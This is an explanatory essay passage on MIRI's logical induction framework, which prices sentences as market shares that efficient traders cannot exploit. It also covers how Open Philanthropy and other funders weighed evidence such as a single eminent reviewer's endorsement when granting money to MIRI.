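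The online-learning paper was about patterns. For example, we can give a very distant digit of pi about a 10% chance of being a 7 without computing it, because about one in ten of the known digits is a 7. That frequency is the best available guide if there is no quick way to predict the distant digits.

A reasoner can have either ability without the other. It could give probability 1 to "this digit is a 7" and 0 to each of the other nine digits. The ten probabilities add up to 1, as logic requires, but they don't reflect the pattern. A forecaster that only counts how often similar statements have been true can learn the pattern but still give inconsistent probabilities, because one statement can belong to several classes with different track records. In the comments under MIRI's 2016 fundraising appeal, Soares described a worse conflict, in which the straightforward algorithm for either ability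 ruled out the other.

### Beliefs as prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) derives both abilities from a single requirement. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. The price of a share in sentence φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. The reasoner has to buy and sell at its own prices, so bad beliefs can lose it money.

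The reasoner learns which sentences have been proved from a deductive process, a program that produces a growing list of them. The list on day n, called Dₙ, might contain, for example, every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to assign probabilities to sentences well before they are proved.

A trader is a rule that produces an order each day, such as "buy 4 shares of this sentence and sell 3 of that one". Its orders can depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but must vary continuously with them, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price crosses a threshold. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

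The limit on computing time separates this theory from older ones. A traditional argument for the rules of probability is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker can do the same to anyone who doesn't know a logical fact that the bookmaker knows, so avoiding every possible Dutch book would require knowing all of logic. Garrabrant and colleagues require protection only against bookmakers with limited computing time.

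It remains to define what it means to beat the market. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it agrees with Dₙ under the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". In each plausible world a trader has a net worth, which is its cash balance plus the value of its shares if that world is the real one. If Tᵢ is the trade on day i and W(T) is the value of T in world W, the definition looks at the whole set

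{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n }.

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above, meaning that the trader's potential losses are limited but its potential gains are not.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. The trader's position is worst on day 9, when it has spent $4.50 on shares that are worthless in some plausible worlds. From day 10, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader makes 50 cents on each one and its profit grows without limit.

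A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If it buys 10 shares of one sentence at 20 cents and 10 of another at 30 cents, it spends $5. Once the deductive process proves that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this roughly as meaning that no polynomial-time strategy earns unlimited profits while risking a finite amount. A reasoner whose prices meet the criterion is called a logical inductor.

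### A digit of pi priced at five cents

The criterion forces the price of a statement about a distant digit of pi towards 10 cents, even though it does not mention digits or frequencies. The statements, one for each day, have the form "this digit of pi is a 7", and each is about a digit too distant for anyone to compute that day. This result assumes that one in ten of the statements is true, and that no efficient method can pick out a subsequence with a different proportion.

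Now suppose that a share in each day's statement always costs $0.05. A trader buys one share, waits until the deductive process settles that digit, and then buys a share in the current day's statement. Each share pays $1 one time in ten, so the average profit per share is 0.10 × $1 − $0.05 = $0.05. After 2,000 settled purchases the trader has spent $100 and received about $200, and the profit keeps growing without limit.

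The trader has to wait to limit its losses. If it bought a share every day and no digit was settled in the first 1,000 days, it would have spent $50, and in some plausible world none of those digits would be a 7. The possible loss would grow with the delays, so the trader would not meet the definition of exploitation. If it holds only one unsettled share at a time, it never has more than 5 cents at stake on unknown digits. It can still have bad luck with the settled digits, but it can lose only a finite amount this way, because the proportion of 7s among its purchases must approach one in ten.

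A trader can therefore exploit a market that keeps charging 5 cents, so that market is not a logical inductor. The same is true of any market whose price is below 10 cents by a fixed margin on infinitely many days. If the price is 15 cents, a trader can sell shares instead, collecting 15 cents each time and paying out $1 one time in ten, again for an average profit of 5 cents. Only a price that approaches 10 cents removes both opportunities. Once the deductive process reaches a particular digit, the price of the statement about it moves to $1 or to zero.

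In the actual proof, the trader's orders must vary continuously with the price. With suitable settings, the trader would buy a full share at 6 cents or less, half a share at 7 cents, and nothing at 8 cents or more.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

It is not obvious that any program can meet the criterion, because there are infinitely many traders and each can react to the prices the program is about to set. Garrabrant and colleagues first solve the problem for a single trader and then merge all the traders into one.

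Suppose a rule raises the price of whatever a single trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot make a profit in any world. The program searches by brute force for fractions close enough to those prices that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so its total gain over all days is at most $1.

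To merge the traders, the program first limits each one to a budget of b dollars by scaling down any order that could take its losses beyond b in a plausible world. It then adds up the traders' orders across all whole-number budgets, giving trader k's orders at budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Only the first n traders take part on day n, which keeps the calculation finite.

The weighted losses of all these traders together cannot exceed $2, because the sum of b × 2⁻ᵇ over all b is 2. If any one trader could make unlimited profits, the merged trader would therefore make unlimited profits too, however small that trader's weight. But the program sets its prices so that the merged trader gains at most $1, so no efficient trader can exploit them.

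Continuity also makes it possible to price paradoxical sentences. One such sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would balance their orders. When their orders vary continuously with the price, there is always a price in between at which they neither buy nor sell. For a sequence of such sentences, the price approaches 50 cents, eventually so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 50 it will be on.

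### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 features that earlier writers had wanted, or that seemed desirable, in a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of these features, being runnable on a computer and not being exploitable by efficient traders, and then proved that ten others follow. In most of the proofs, as in the argument about pi, they assume the market lacks the feature and construct a trader that would profit as a result.

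As a result, the price of every sentence eventually settles, since otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy it at a low price and sell it at a high one. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, so a sentence never ends up less probable than one that implies it.

A logical inductor also learns to assign high prices to provable sentences before their proofs are found. If an efficient program can write out an endless sequence of provable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof will not appear for an astronomically long time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

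Prices come to satisfy logical relations just as quickly. For the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs on the nth input add up to nearly $1 by day n, once n is large enough. This result and the one about pi show that a logical inductor has both of the abilities that the earlier papers had treated separately. The criterion implies everything that *Inductive Coherence* had required.

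A logical inductor also has a form of trust in its own reasoning, which was hard to achieve in Vingean reflection. The probability it assigns to a sentence today comes to match the probability it expects to assign later. For any computable bound on proof length, it becomes confident that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction within that bound, though it never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out, because the trust is probabilistic and does not require a proof.

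A funder who simply counted these properties would overrate the result, because some are easy to achieve. A program could assign every sentence probability 0 and change it to 1 when a proof appears, and in the limit it would be certain of all and only the provable sentences. A different algorithm from 2012 had already achieved consistency in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues point out both facts and say that the main appeal of their result is how early the beliefs become reasonable.

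### What the theorem does not guarantee

"Early" here means early compared with the proofs. The guarantees still concern only the long run. One of the paper's theorems is that changing a market's prices on finitely many days does not affect whether it meets the criterion. For example, a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if every price were set to zero on day 23.

There is also no general way to calculate how long one must wait for good prices. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence was provable. One could then determine whether a sentence was provable by searching for a proof while watching the sentence's price. If a proof exists, the search will find it. If none exists, the price settles below $1, so on some day after a computed deadline it will be lower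 than a provable sentence's price could be. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no program can compute the deadlines.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal", though the exact figure depends on details they leave open, such as the order of the traders. The algorithm also has no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about. The paper describes it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

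Logical induction is a much stronger result than *Inductive Coherence*, but the theorem about changed prices shows that the adviser's complaint about eventual guarantees applies to it too.

### What the proof was evidence of

Beckstead's second question was whether MIRI's results advanced its own agenda, and the theorem was strong evidence that they did. MIRI had named logical uncertainty as a central problem two years earlier. Philosophers and logicians had asked for many of the features on the paper's list between the 1950s and the 1990s, so MIRI did not invent those features to suit an algorithm it had already found. MIRI did choose which features to list, but its algorithm lacks several of them. One of the missing features, that belief in a general law should approach certainty as its instances are confirmed, is incompatible with two that the algorithm has.

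The result also included a proof that an algorithm could meet the logical induction criterion, so it offered more than an elegant definition. Earlier work had shown that no program can even approximate some attractive combinations of features, and without the proof, this criterion might have been impossible to meet too.

Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction a partial solution to one of the agenda's four problems. In 2015 Soares had set MIRI a benchmark he called very ambitious, a "fully naturalized AIXI by 2020". AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that combines Solomonoff's predictor with a rule for choosing actions, and a naturalised version would be part of the world it acts on. In its 2016 appeal MIRI described logical induction as a promising step towards that goal, with open questions about how far the method could go.

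A funder also had to allow for this being MIRI's best result. MIRI released ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being outstanding if the group is strong and a 5% chance if it is weak. Picking one paper at random and finding it outstanding multiplies the odds that the group is strong by four. But the chance that at least one of ten papers is outstanding is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, for a strong group and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, for a weak one. Knowing only that the best of ten is outstanding therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.2.

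Progress on the agenda raises the chance of reducing risk only in proportion to what the agenda is worth. Suppose logical induction raises the chance of completing the agenda from 50% to 70% in the earlier example, where the funder put the overall chance at 4.5%. The overall chance then rises to 6.3%. The funder must still base the 10% chance that a completed agenda would make AI safer on something other than the theorem.

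### Relevance to real AI systems

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use. They hope the ideas will carry over to practical methods, and they cite Solomonoff's predictor as a precedent. No computer can run that predictor, but its basic method of consulting many experts, rewarding accurate ones and penalising complicated ones is now common in statistics and machine learning. This resemblance does not show that practitioners got the method from Solomonoff.

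Logical induction adds to this method the idea that a trader can improve the prices without knowing what the sentences are about, whereas an ordinary expert has to predict something. For example, if a sentence and its double negation have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one without understanding either. An engineer might be able to use many small consistency checks of this kind in a practical system, but the paper does not present such a system.

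Soares gave a more direct argument for relevance in his replies to the reviewers. He described a function that takes an AI system's next action as input and returns how good the world will be if the system takes it. To act well, the system has to find an action that gives a high output. It cannot finish computing the function, so it must estimate the result, which is a case of logical uncertainty.

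This argument makes it likely that any advanced AI system will face the problem, but it does not establish that designers need a theory of it, since people reason about unfinished calculations all the time without one. Soares himself noted that humans more or less manage to trust their own reasoning. His answer returned to his disagreement with the advisers about how much safety depends on a principled understanding of a system's reasoning, and the existence of an ideal reasoner is not evidence for either side of that disagreement.

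One adviser wanted to know whether a particular, fixed system was behaving reasonably. Logical induction cannot answer that question even in principle, because of the theorem about changing prices on finitely many days. Any finite record of beliefs, however foolish, could be the start of a logical inductor, and any finite record of sensible beliefs could be the start of a system that later goes wrong. So no finite test could show whether a real system meets the criterion. Engineers would need a different result, linking a system's performance over a limited period to some approximate version of the criterion.

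Soares agreed that research on fixed systems was worthwhile. But he thought machine learning researchers were already well placed to do it, so MIRI would add more by working on problems they were unlikely to take up. This argument for dividing the work holds only if the neglected problems matter.

### Yudkowsky's view of progress

In the email where he warned against looking for technical difficulty, Yudkowsky also described progress as a series of stages, using the off switch as his example. People first joke about the danger, then recognise utility indifference as an open problem. Next they solve it for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. Much later, they find a version that works with whatever machine learning techniques are then in use. Yudkowsky thought much of the benefit came from getting more people past the first stage, which takes little mathematics.

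He also said that hard proofs might mislead because researchers compete to look impressive, which draws them to problems where they can show intelligence through proofs. He expected the simple core of a usable technique to fit into about three paragraphs. He compared it with Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect, which contains complicated theorems about the simple idea of a causal model. He expected only the simple part to carry over to real AI systems.

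Logical induction fits this description better than its length suggests. The paper and its appendices run to well over 100 pages, but the criterion can be stated in one sentence, and the main idea behind the algorithm is to set prices at which a merged trader cannot profit. Most of the remaining pages prove consequences. So on Yudkowsky's view, the funder should have been more impressed by the criterion than by the proofs.

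Soares took a similar view of the two earlier papers. He wrote under MIRI's appeal that their results were fairly easy to get once someone was looking for them, and that the proof in the online-learning paper had taken less than a week. He thought Garrabrant had taken the impressive step by starting from AIXI's failure to reason about itself, identifying two separate abilities that might repair it, and noticing that the obvious ways of getting them conflicted. Soares suggested that reviewers had mostly judged how hard it was to turn these insights into theorems, because the difficulty of having an insight is much harder to judge afterwards.

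Gregory, a sceptical commenter, replied that unusual insights were hard for outsiders to recognise until MIRI turned them into tangible accomplishments, such as good papers or esteem from others in the field. Gregory had a point, because a funder who stops rewarding difficulty without adopting another standard has to take the researchers' word for which of their simple ideas are deep.

"Logical Induction" suggests three better signs of progress. A funder can check whether researchers stated the problem, and what would count as solving it, before they had a solution. It can also check how many features follow from the central definition beyond those the researchers aimed for. Here they aimed for two and got ten more, although the criterion covers every efficiently computable trader and was bound to have many consequences. Finally, the funder can check whether the new idea explains earlier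 failures, as the criterion did by replacing two conflicting methods with one. An outside mathematician could assess all of this without being impressed by the proofs.

None of these checks measures relevance to AI safety, so a theory could pass them all and still describe a kind of reasoner that no one will ever build. The checks would only help a funder distinguish conceptual progress from a display of technical skill, the distinction Yudkowsky thought reviewers would miss.

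### When AI systems can write the proof

By 2026 AI systems could prove hard theorems, which makes a hard proof weaker evidence of a researcher's skill, whether or not Yudkowsky was right. Such a proof used to be informative because weak researchers could rarely produce one. Suppose a strong theorist working unaided had a 40% chance of proving a result within a year, and a weak one had a 5% chance. A proof would multiply the odds that the theorist was strong by 8. If both can give the problem to an AI system, their chances might be 90% and 75%, and the same proof would multiply the odds by only 1.2.

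With these numbers, failure to find a proof is more informative when the theorist has an AI system. It multiplies the odds by 10/25, or 0.4, compared with 60/95, or about 0.63, for an unaided theorist. A funder might therefore come to treat proofs as a minimum requirement.

A proof is still evidence about the result itself, whoever or whatever wrote it. The logical induction proof, for example, shows that an algorithm meets a definition. If a computer has checked the proof, the funder has less need of an expert to look for gaps like the one a reviewer found in the online-learning paper. But someone must still check that the formal statement means what the researchers say it means, and a funder deciding on a grant for the next two years must judge the researchers as well as their last result.

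Soares's account of the earlier papers suggests that an AI system could have saved MIRI most of the week it spent on the online-learning proof, but that someone would first have needed the skill to see that the theorem was worth proving. A funder could ask theorists to keep dated records of the questions they posed and the definitions they rejected, including those that led nowhere. These records would be good evidence of skill only while AI systems were worse at choosing questions than at answering them.

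## Relying on one eminent researcher's endorsement

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million in October 2017, a year after its first grant of $500,000. Logical induction had been public for most of that year, and anyone with the right training could check the proof. The new development the funder reported was that one eminent researcher had read the work and thought very highly of it.

### What the review changed

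Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described them as a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. At least one of the funder's close advisers considered the reviewer outstanding, as did the machine learning community generally. The funder had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work.

These qualifications dealt with some obvious reasons to discount praise for MIRI. Gregory Lewis, the sceptical commenter who had asked MIRI for tangible accomplishments, noted in 2016 that the people blogging about logical induction were already in MIRI's circle. A leading machine learning researcher's reputation, by contrast, did not depend on MIRI. The adviser's rating also meant the funder did not have to rely on fame alone.

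The review also filled a gap, since in 2016 only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed logical induction, after hearing a presentation. MIRI considered logical induction more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy expected to remain very uncertain about this until it could study a written version.

The funder's advisers had not changed their minds, and the balance of their opinions and arguments still left it sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable. However, the funder now saw a "much more robust" case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, taking into account how different it was from other work on AI safety.

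A funder can believe this and still expect the research to fail. Suppose it initially saw a 50% chance that MIRI's approach was viable and a 10% chance that a viable approach would prove extremely valuable, which gives an overall chance of 5%. If the review raised the first figure to 80%, the overall chance would rise to 8%. The funder would be much surer that the approach was viable, but would still put the probability of failure at 92%.

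Open Philanthropy also said that one such review alone would not generally lead it to make a comparable grant to a lab. It treated the review as a significant addition to its 2016 case for supporting MIRI, which rested on MIRI's thoughtfulness about AI risk, unusual perspective, long history in the field and values shared with the funder.

The size of the grant is weak evidence of how strong the praise was. The total was 7.5 times that of the first grant, but it covered three years, so annual support was only 2.5 times as large, at $1.25 million. This was less than the $1.5 million a year that the funder had decided against in 2016. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the annual sum was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and MIRI had to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than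 half of an organisation's budget, to keep the organisation from depending on it too heavily.

The funder's other stated reason for the increase was that it had made more grants in AI safety since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement. This reason was unrelated to logical induction, and could have justified some increase even if the funder's opinion of the research had stayed the same. Another donor who took the whole increase as a sign of better research would have read too much into it.

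### The case for backing one enthusiast

Karnofsky had defended this kind of decision in an essay on "hits-based giving", which Open Philanthropy published in April 2016. He argued that a few enormous successes may account for most of the good a funder does. By this reasoning, a grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is worth as much as one that will certainly prevent 500. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, who, according to a history of the contraceptive pill, was the only funder of crucial early research on it. He acknowledged that such stories may leave out many failures.

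Karnofsky thought a funder should sometimes side with particular experts against others, because if nearly all experts already favour an idea, someone else has probably funded it. Coefficient Giving still makes this argument under its new name. He also expected compromises among people with very different views to be defensible but rarely extraordinary. But he considered it a bad sign if no expert agreed with the funder. By this reasoning, the first eminent supporter matters more than the second or third, because the first removes the bad sign.

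Many venture capital firms also rely on one person's judgment when making early investments. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest American firms and received 35 replies. For the earliest investments, 60% of the firms let a single partner go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30% allowed it unless someone vetoed it. The same firms mostly required broader agreement for later-stage companies.

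In the study's model, each partner can judge a different feature of a company, such as its product or its team, and the company's value is the sum of these features. Suppose five partners give one company scores of 50, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and another company five scores of 5. The first is worth 54 and the second 25, but a majority would prefer the second. When high scores are rare but enormous, the most valuable companies usually resemble the first. In an example with five partners and 25 investments, the chance of backing at least one company that returned ten times its cost was 55.7% if one champion was enough and 20.2% under majority voting.

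*Catching outliers*, a later version of the study by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, concludes that relying on a champion is best only if extreme successes contribute enough of the total value. The earlier version shows that the method can fail when partners have private reasons to promote pet projects.

Evidence from real decisions is mixed. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, used the internal scores of an American startup accelerator, a programme that invests in young companies and trains their founders. They compared 48 companies it chose by average score with 63 it would have chosen by each company's highest score. The 48 were less likely to go out of business, but there was some evidence that the 63 included more of the very large successes. The comparison is biased towards choosing by average score, because the 48 also received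 the accelerator's money and help, which may have kept some of them in business.

Fitzgerald and Ray also found that judges working alone gave scores 8–11% higher to founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or former school. These judges' scores predicted a company's later performance less well than other judges' scores did. Discussion with colleagues reduced the bias. One person's excitement may therefore come from insight or from personal affinity, and funders cannot tell which from the score alone.

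MIRI's research was the kind of long shot Karnofsky had in mind, but it fits the venture capital model poorly in one respect. In that model, one exceptional strength can make up for several weaknesses because the features add together. In the earlier example of a grant to MIRI, however, the probabilities multiplied, so even brilliant mathematics could not make up for a very low chance that the agenda would make AI safer. A champion of logical induction would have needed to see something about its relevance to safety that the sceptical advisers had missed, and Open Philanthropy did not say whether the reviewer had done so.

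The 2017 decision also differed from the ideal in Karnofsky's essay, which was a trusted staff member who knew a subject deeply, was very excited about a grant and could answer questions about its weaknesses. Dewey was the staff member who had studied MIRI's agenda most closely, and he had been unconvinced in 2016. The enthusiasm came from outside the funder's staff, so the funder was relying on someone else's understanding.

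### Choosing a reviewer or finding an enthusiast

A favourable review is weaker evidence if the funder had to look hard for it. Suppose a reviewer is enthusiastic about good work 40% of the time and about poor work 10% of the time. If the funder picks one reviewer in advance and that person is enthusiastic, the likelihood ratio in favour of the work being good is 0.4/0.1 = 4.

Suppose the funder asks twelve people, the number who reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, including both advisers and outsiders. If the work is poor, the chance that at least one of them is enthusiastic is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If it is good, the chance is 1 − 0.6¹², or 99.8%. If the funder learns only that somebody liked the work, the likelihood ratio favoring good work over poor is about 1.4.

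The other reviewers' opinions matter even more. Good work should excite about five of the twelve reviewers, and poor work about one. Knowing that exactly one was enthusiastic therefore gives the funder strong evidence that the work is poor. The table shows how each finding would change the estimate of a funder who initially gave the work a 20% chance of being good, assuming that the reviewers judge independently.

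| What the funder learns | Likelihood ratio | New probability that the work is good |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, picked in advance, is enthusiastic | 4 | 50% |
| At least one of three is enthusiastic | 2.9 | 42% |
| At least one of twelve is enthusiastic | 1.4 | 26% |
| Exactly one of twelve is enthusiastic | 0.05 | 1% |

The last row would describe 2017 unfairly. Christiano was the only one of those twelve people who had reviewed logical induction, so the other eleven's lack of enthusiasm was evidence about MIRI's other papers, not this result. It still mattered for a general support grant, which would pay for whatever MIRI did next.

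Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked about logical induction. It said it could previously find no one comparable, which suggests it had been looking for an eminent supporter, or had at least noticed the lack of one. If a funder asks people one at a time and stops at the first enthusiast, each earlier refusal multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. The ratio is 2.7 if the second person asked is the first enthusiast. If it is the fifth, the ratio is 0.8, and the funder should be slightly less confident than before it asked anyone.

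Few people could have met the strict criteria, which made it less likely that the funder had found an enthusiast by luck. But the funder did not say whether it set the criteria before reading the review. If a leading logician had praised the paper instead, the funder might have listed other qualifications and been just as impressed. The requirement that "at least one" adviser rate the reviewer as outstanding was also easier to meet than a requirement that most of them do so.

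An endorsement is stronger evidence when the reviewer is hard to impress. If a reviewer is enthusiastic about 40% of good work but only 2% of poor work, an enthusiastic review is 20 times as likely for good work as for poor work. With three such reviewers, enthusiasm from at least one is still about 13 times as likely for good work. Eminence would justify this much trust only if outstanding researchers are also unusually good at recognising other people's outstanding work. Conference data suggest caution about assuming that. When Beygelzimer and colleagues gave the same NeurIPS papers to two committees, each rejected outright about half of the papers that the other had picked out for special attention. Committees consider how widely a paper will appeal when they make these picks, so the figure probably exaggerates their disagreement about quality.

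Few people could have qualified to write the 2017 review, so it was probably closer to a review from someone picked in advance than to the best of twelve. With the 40% and 10% used here, a ratio between 2 and 4 seems reasonable. That justifies taking MIRI more seriously, but the advisers could still well be right.

Some later funders have explicitly made it a rule to rely on one enthusiast. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes a procedure designed to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund, even if others are not. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that twelve evaluators advised the donor Jaan Tallinn, six of them in the main track. If all six considered an application, the same numbers would give a ratio of about 2 for "at least one is excited". Outsiders can calculate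 this because the fund published the number of evaluators.

### What outsiders could not check

Anonymity mattered little to Open Philanthropy, which knew who the reviewer was and could ask further questions. Other donors had to take Open Philanthropy's word for the reviewer's standing and independence. They could not find out whether the reviewer had friends at MIRI or had often praised papers that came to nothing. A donor who later heard a famous researcher praise logical induction would not know whether that researcher was the anonymous reviewer or someone else.

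Readers could not see the reviewer's argument either. A few months after the grant, a philosopher of science asked Open Philanthropy what criteria it had used. It replied that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning, and that it did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's identity. She objected that a panel would have been a better check on one person's biases and blind spots. A defender of the grant answered that the field was too new to have an established group of experts to draw a panel from.

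Outsiders lost more by not seeing the reviewer's reasoning than by not knowing the reviewer's name. In 2016 Open Philanthropy published most of its reviews without names, and readers could still follow the objection to a faulty proof or see that a reviewer had misunderstood something. In 2017 they could not tell whether the reviewer admired the theorem as mathematics, expected it to make AI safer, or both. A donor who already accepted that the proof was correct would draw very different conclusions from each.

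There may have been a good reason for secrecy. Open Philanthropy had reported in 2016 that some mainstream researchers avoided work on AI risk for fear of being associated with MIRI. A prominent scientist might have been willing to review the paper, or to speak frankly about it, only in private. It is not publicly known whether this reviewer had such concerns.

Karnofsky's essay had warned that the funder would not always be able to justify a grant convincingly in writing. It still aimed to tell readers how to reach a confident view of their own. In this case they could read the paper or ask another expert, but they could not examine the opinion that had changed the funder's mind.

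### The Lewis–Shulman bet

The 2017 grant also settled a $1,000 bet between Lewis and Carl Shulman, another researcher interested in AI risk. During the 2016 argument over MIRI's fundraising appeal, Lewis said poor research explained the unfavourable review better than reviewers' failure to understand the work. Shulman was more optimistic. They bet at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would assess its research more favourably, and the winner would choose a charity to receive the money.

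Lewis publicly acknowledged that he had lost. Shulman chose MIRI as the charity, and Lewis wrote that MIRI was evidently doing better on an important problem than he had thought.

The bet made both men commit to a prediction in advance, and it left the verdict to someone else. But it was about a funder's opinion, and there were reasons to expect that opinion to improve even if the research was poor. The first assessment had been harsh and had given little weight to the result that MIRI considered its best. Open Philanthropy had also said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research. If no such case had appeared, it might have stopped funding MIRI without publishing another assessment, and the bet might never have been settled.

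Lewis was right to change his mind somewhat, because the review was new evidence from outside MIRI's circle. Losing the bet gave him no further reason to do so, because the same review had persuaded the funder and decided the bet. Treating the loss as additional evidence for MIRI would have counted one person's opinion twice.

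## Trusting the researchers' record and judgement

Open Philanthropy gave weight to the opinions of MIRI's own staff as well as to the outside reviewer who praised logical induction. Dewey said in 2017 that MIRI's researchers were thoughtful, were very dedicated to the problem, shared the funder's values and had a good record of thinking about risks from AI. Some of them were far more optimistic about agent foundations than he was. Given their qualities and record, he thought it would be a mistake to give their views only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his.

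A group's good reputation can count in favour of anything it works on, including work that nobody outside it has read. Five years before Dewey wrote this, Karnofsky had looked for the same kind of evidence about the same organisation and found little.

### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky then helped to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. GiveWell (2010) wrote in a blog post that people at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, thought critically about how to do as much good as possible and had values that overlapped strongly with its own. But it concluded in the same post that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor.

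Jaan Tallinn tried to supply an endorsement the following year. In a conversation published by GiveWell (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011), he quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of artificial general intelligence. Looks had told a conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, even though it was annoying to admit that he was right. Tallinn also conceded that it was hard to value safety tools so long before anyone might need them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his difficulty.

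In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long explanation of why GiveWell did not recommend the Institute. Part of it criticized the Institute's arguments. He thought complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way, and he saw an over 90% chance that the Institute's central distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" AI would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. The rest was about the Institute's people. He felt he had to give heavy weight to their general competence because the Institute was not repeating something that had worked before.

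He found the endorsements unimpressive. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had not seen either of them endorse the Institute's specific views, and their talks suggested to him that they disagreed. He also thought the Institute could have tested itself by aiming for accomplishments that anyone could recognise, such as a commercially viable invention, but had passed up the chance. This bothered him more because its supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational. He had read most of Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, enjoyed them and disagreed with little. But he compared them to good essays on what makes a basketball player great, which would not show that the writer could play. In 2009, someone had also stolen $118,803 from the Institute, about 22% of that year's budget.

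A funder can apply these tests without understanding the research, but they measure something other than skill at that research. A successful company would show that the Institute's staff were able and could finish things, but it would be little evidence that they could develop a theory of logical uncertainty. People who spend their careers on a neglected branch of pure theory also have less time to win prizes or start companies, so lacking such achievements is weaker evidence against them than against most people who claim unusual ability.

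Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, accepted the criticism of its past competence, and Karnofsky counted this in the Institute's favour. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser wrote that he had solved almost every management problem by reading what experts recommended, asking people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. When he first called the Institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky added that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

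These admissions support Karnofsky's complaint, but they also show that an organisation's record can be a narrow basis for judging it. The Institute had managed its money badly while writing about a risk that Karnofsky's own organisation later made a priority.

### Credit for stating the problem early

Open Philanthropy's 2016 explanation of its first grant to MIRI mainly represented the views of three people, including Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy now listed MIRI's early work as a reason to support it. It knew of MIRI writing publicly and in depth about how to give an AI system the right values as early as 2001, and believed that very few others were paying much attention at the time. Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support in recognition of this work.

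Recognition of this kind is a reward that may encourage other people to take up neglected problems, but it isn't a prediction about MIRI's future technical results. Open Philanthropy also expected MIRI to keep doing good in ways that were hard to foresee. It thought MIRI had already done so, for example by inspiring other researchers and giving early support to two organisations that Open Philanthropy later funded, but it described these benefits as independent of MIRI's technical research. Dewey went further a year later, when he used MIRI's record to support its staff's opinion of the technical agenda.

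People who notice a problem may not be able to solve it, because noticing and solving take different abilities. Someone who takes an unpopular argument seriously for 15 years must be independent-minded and persistent. These qualities help in research, but many people have them and never prove anything important.

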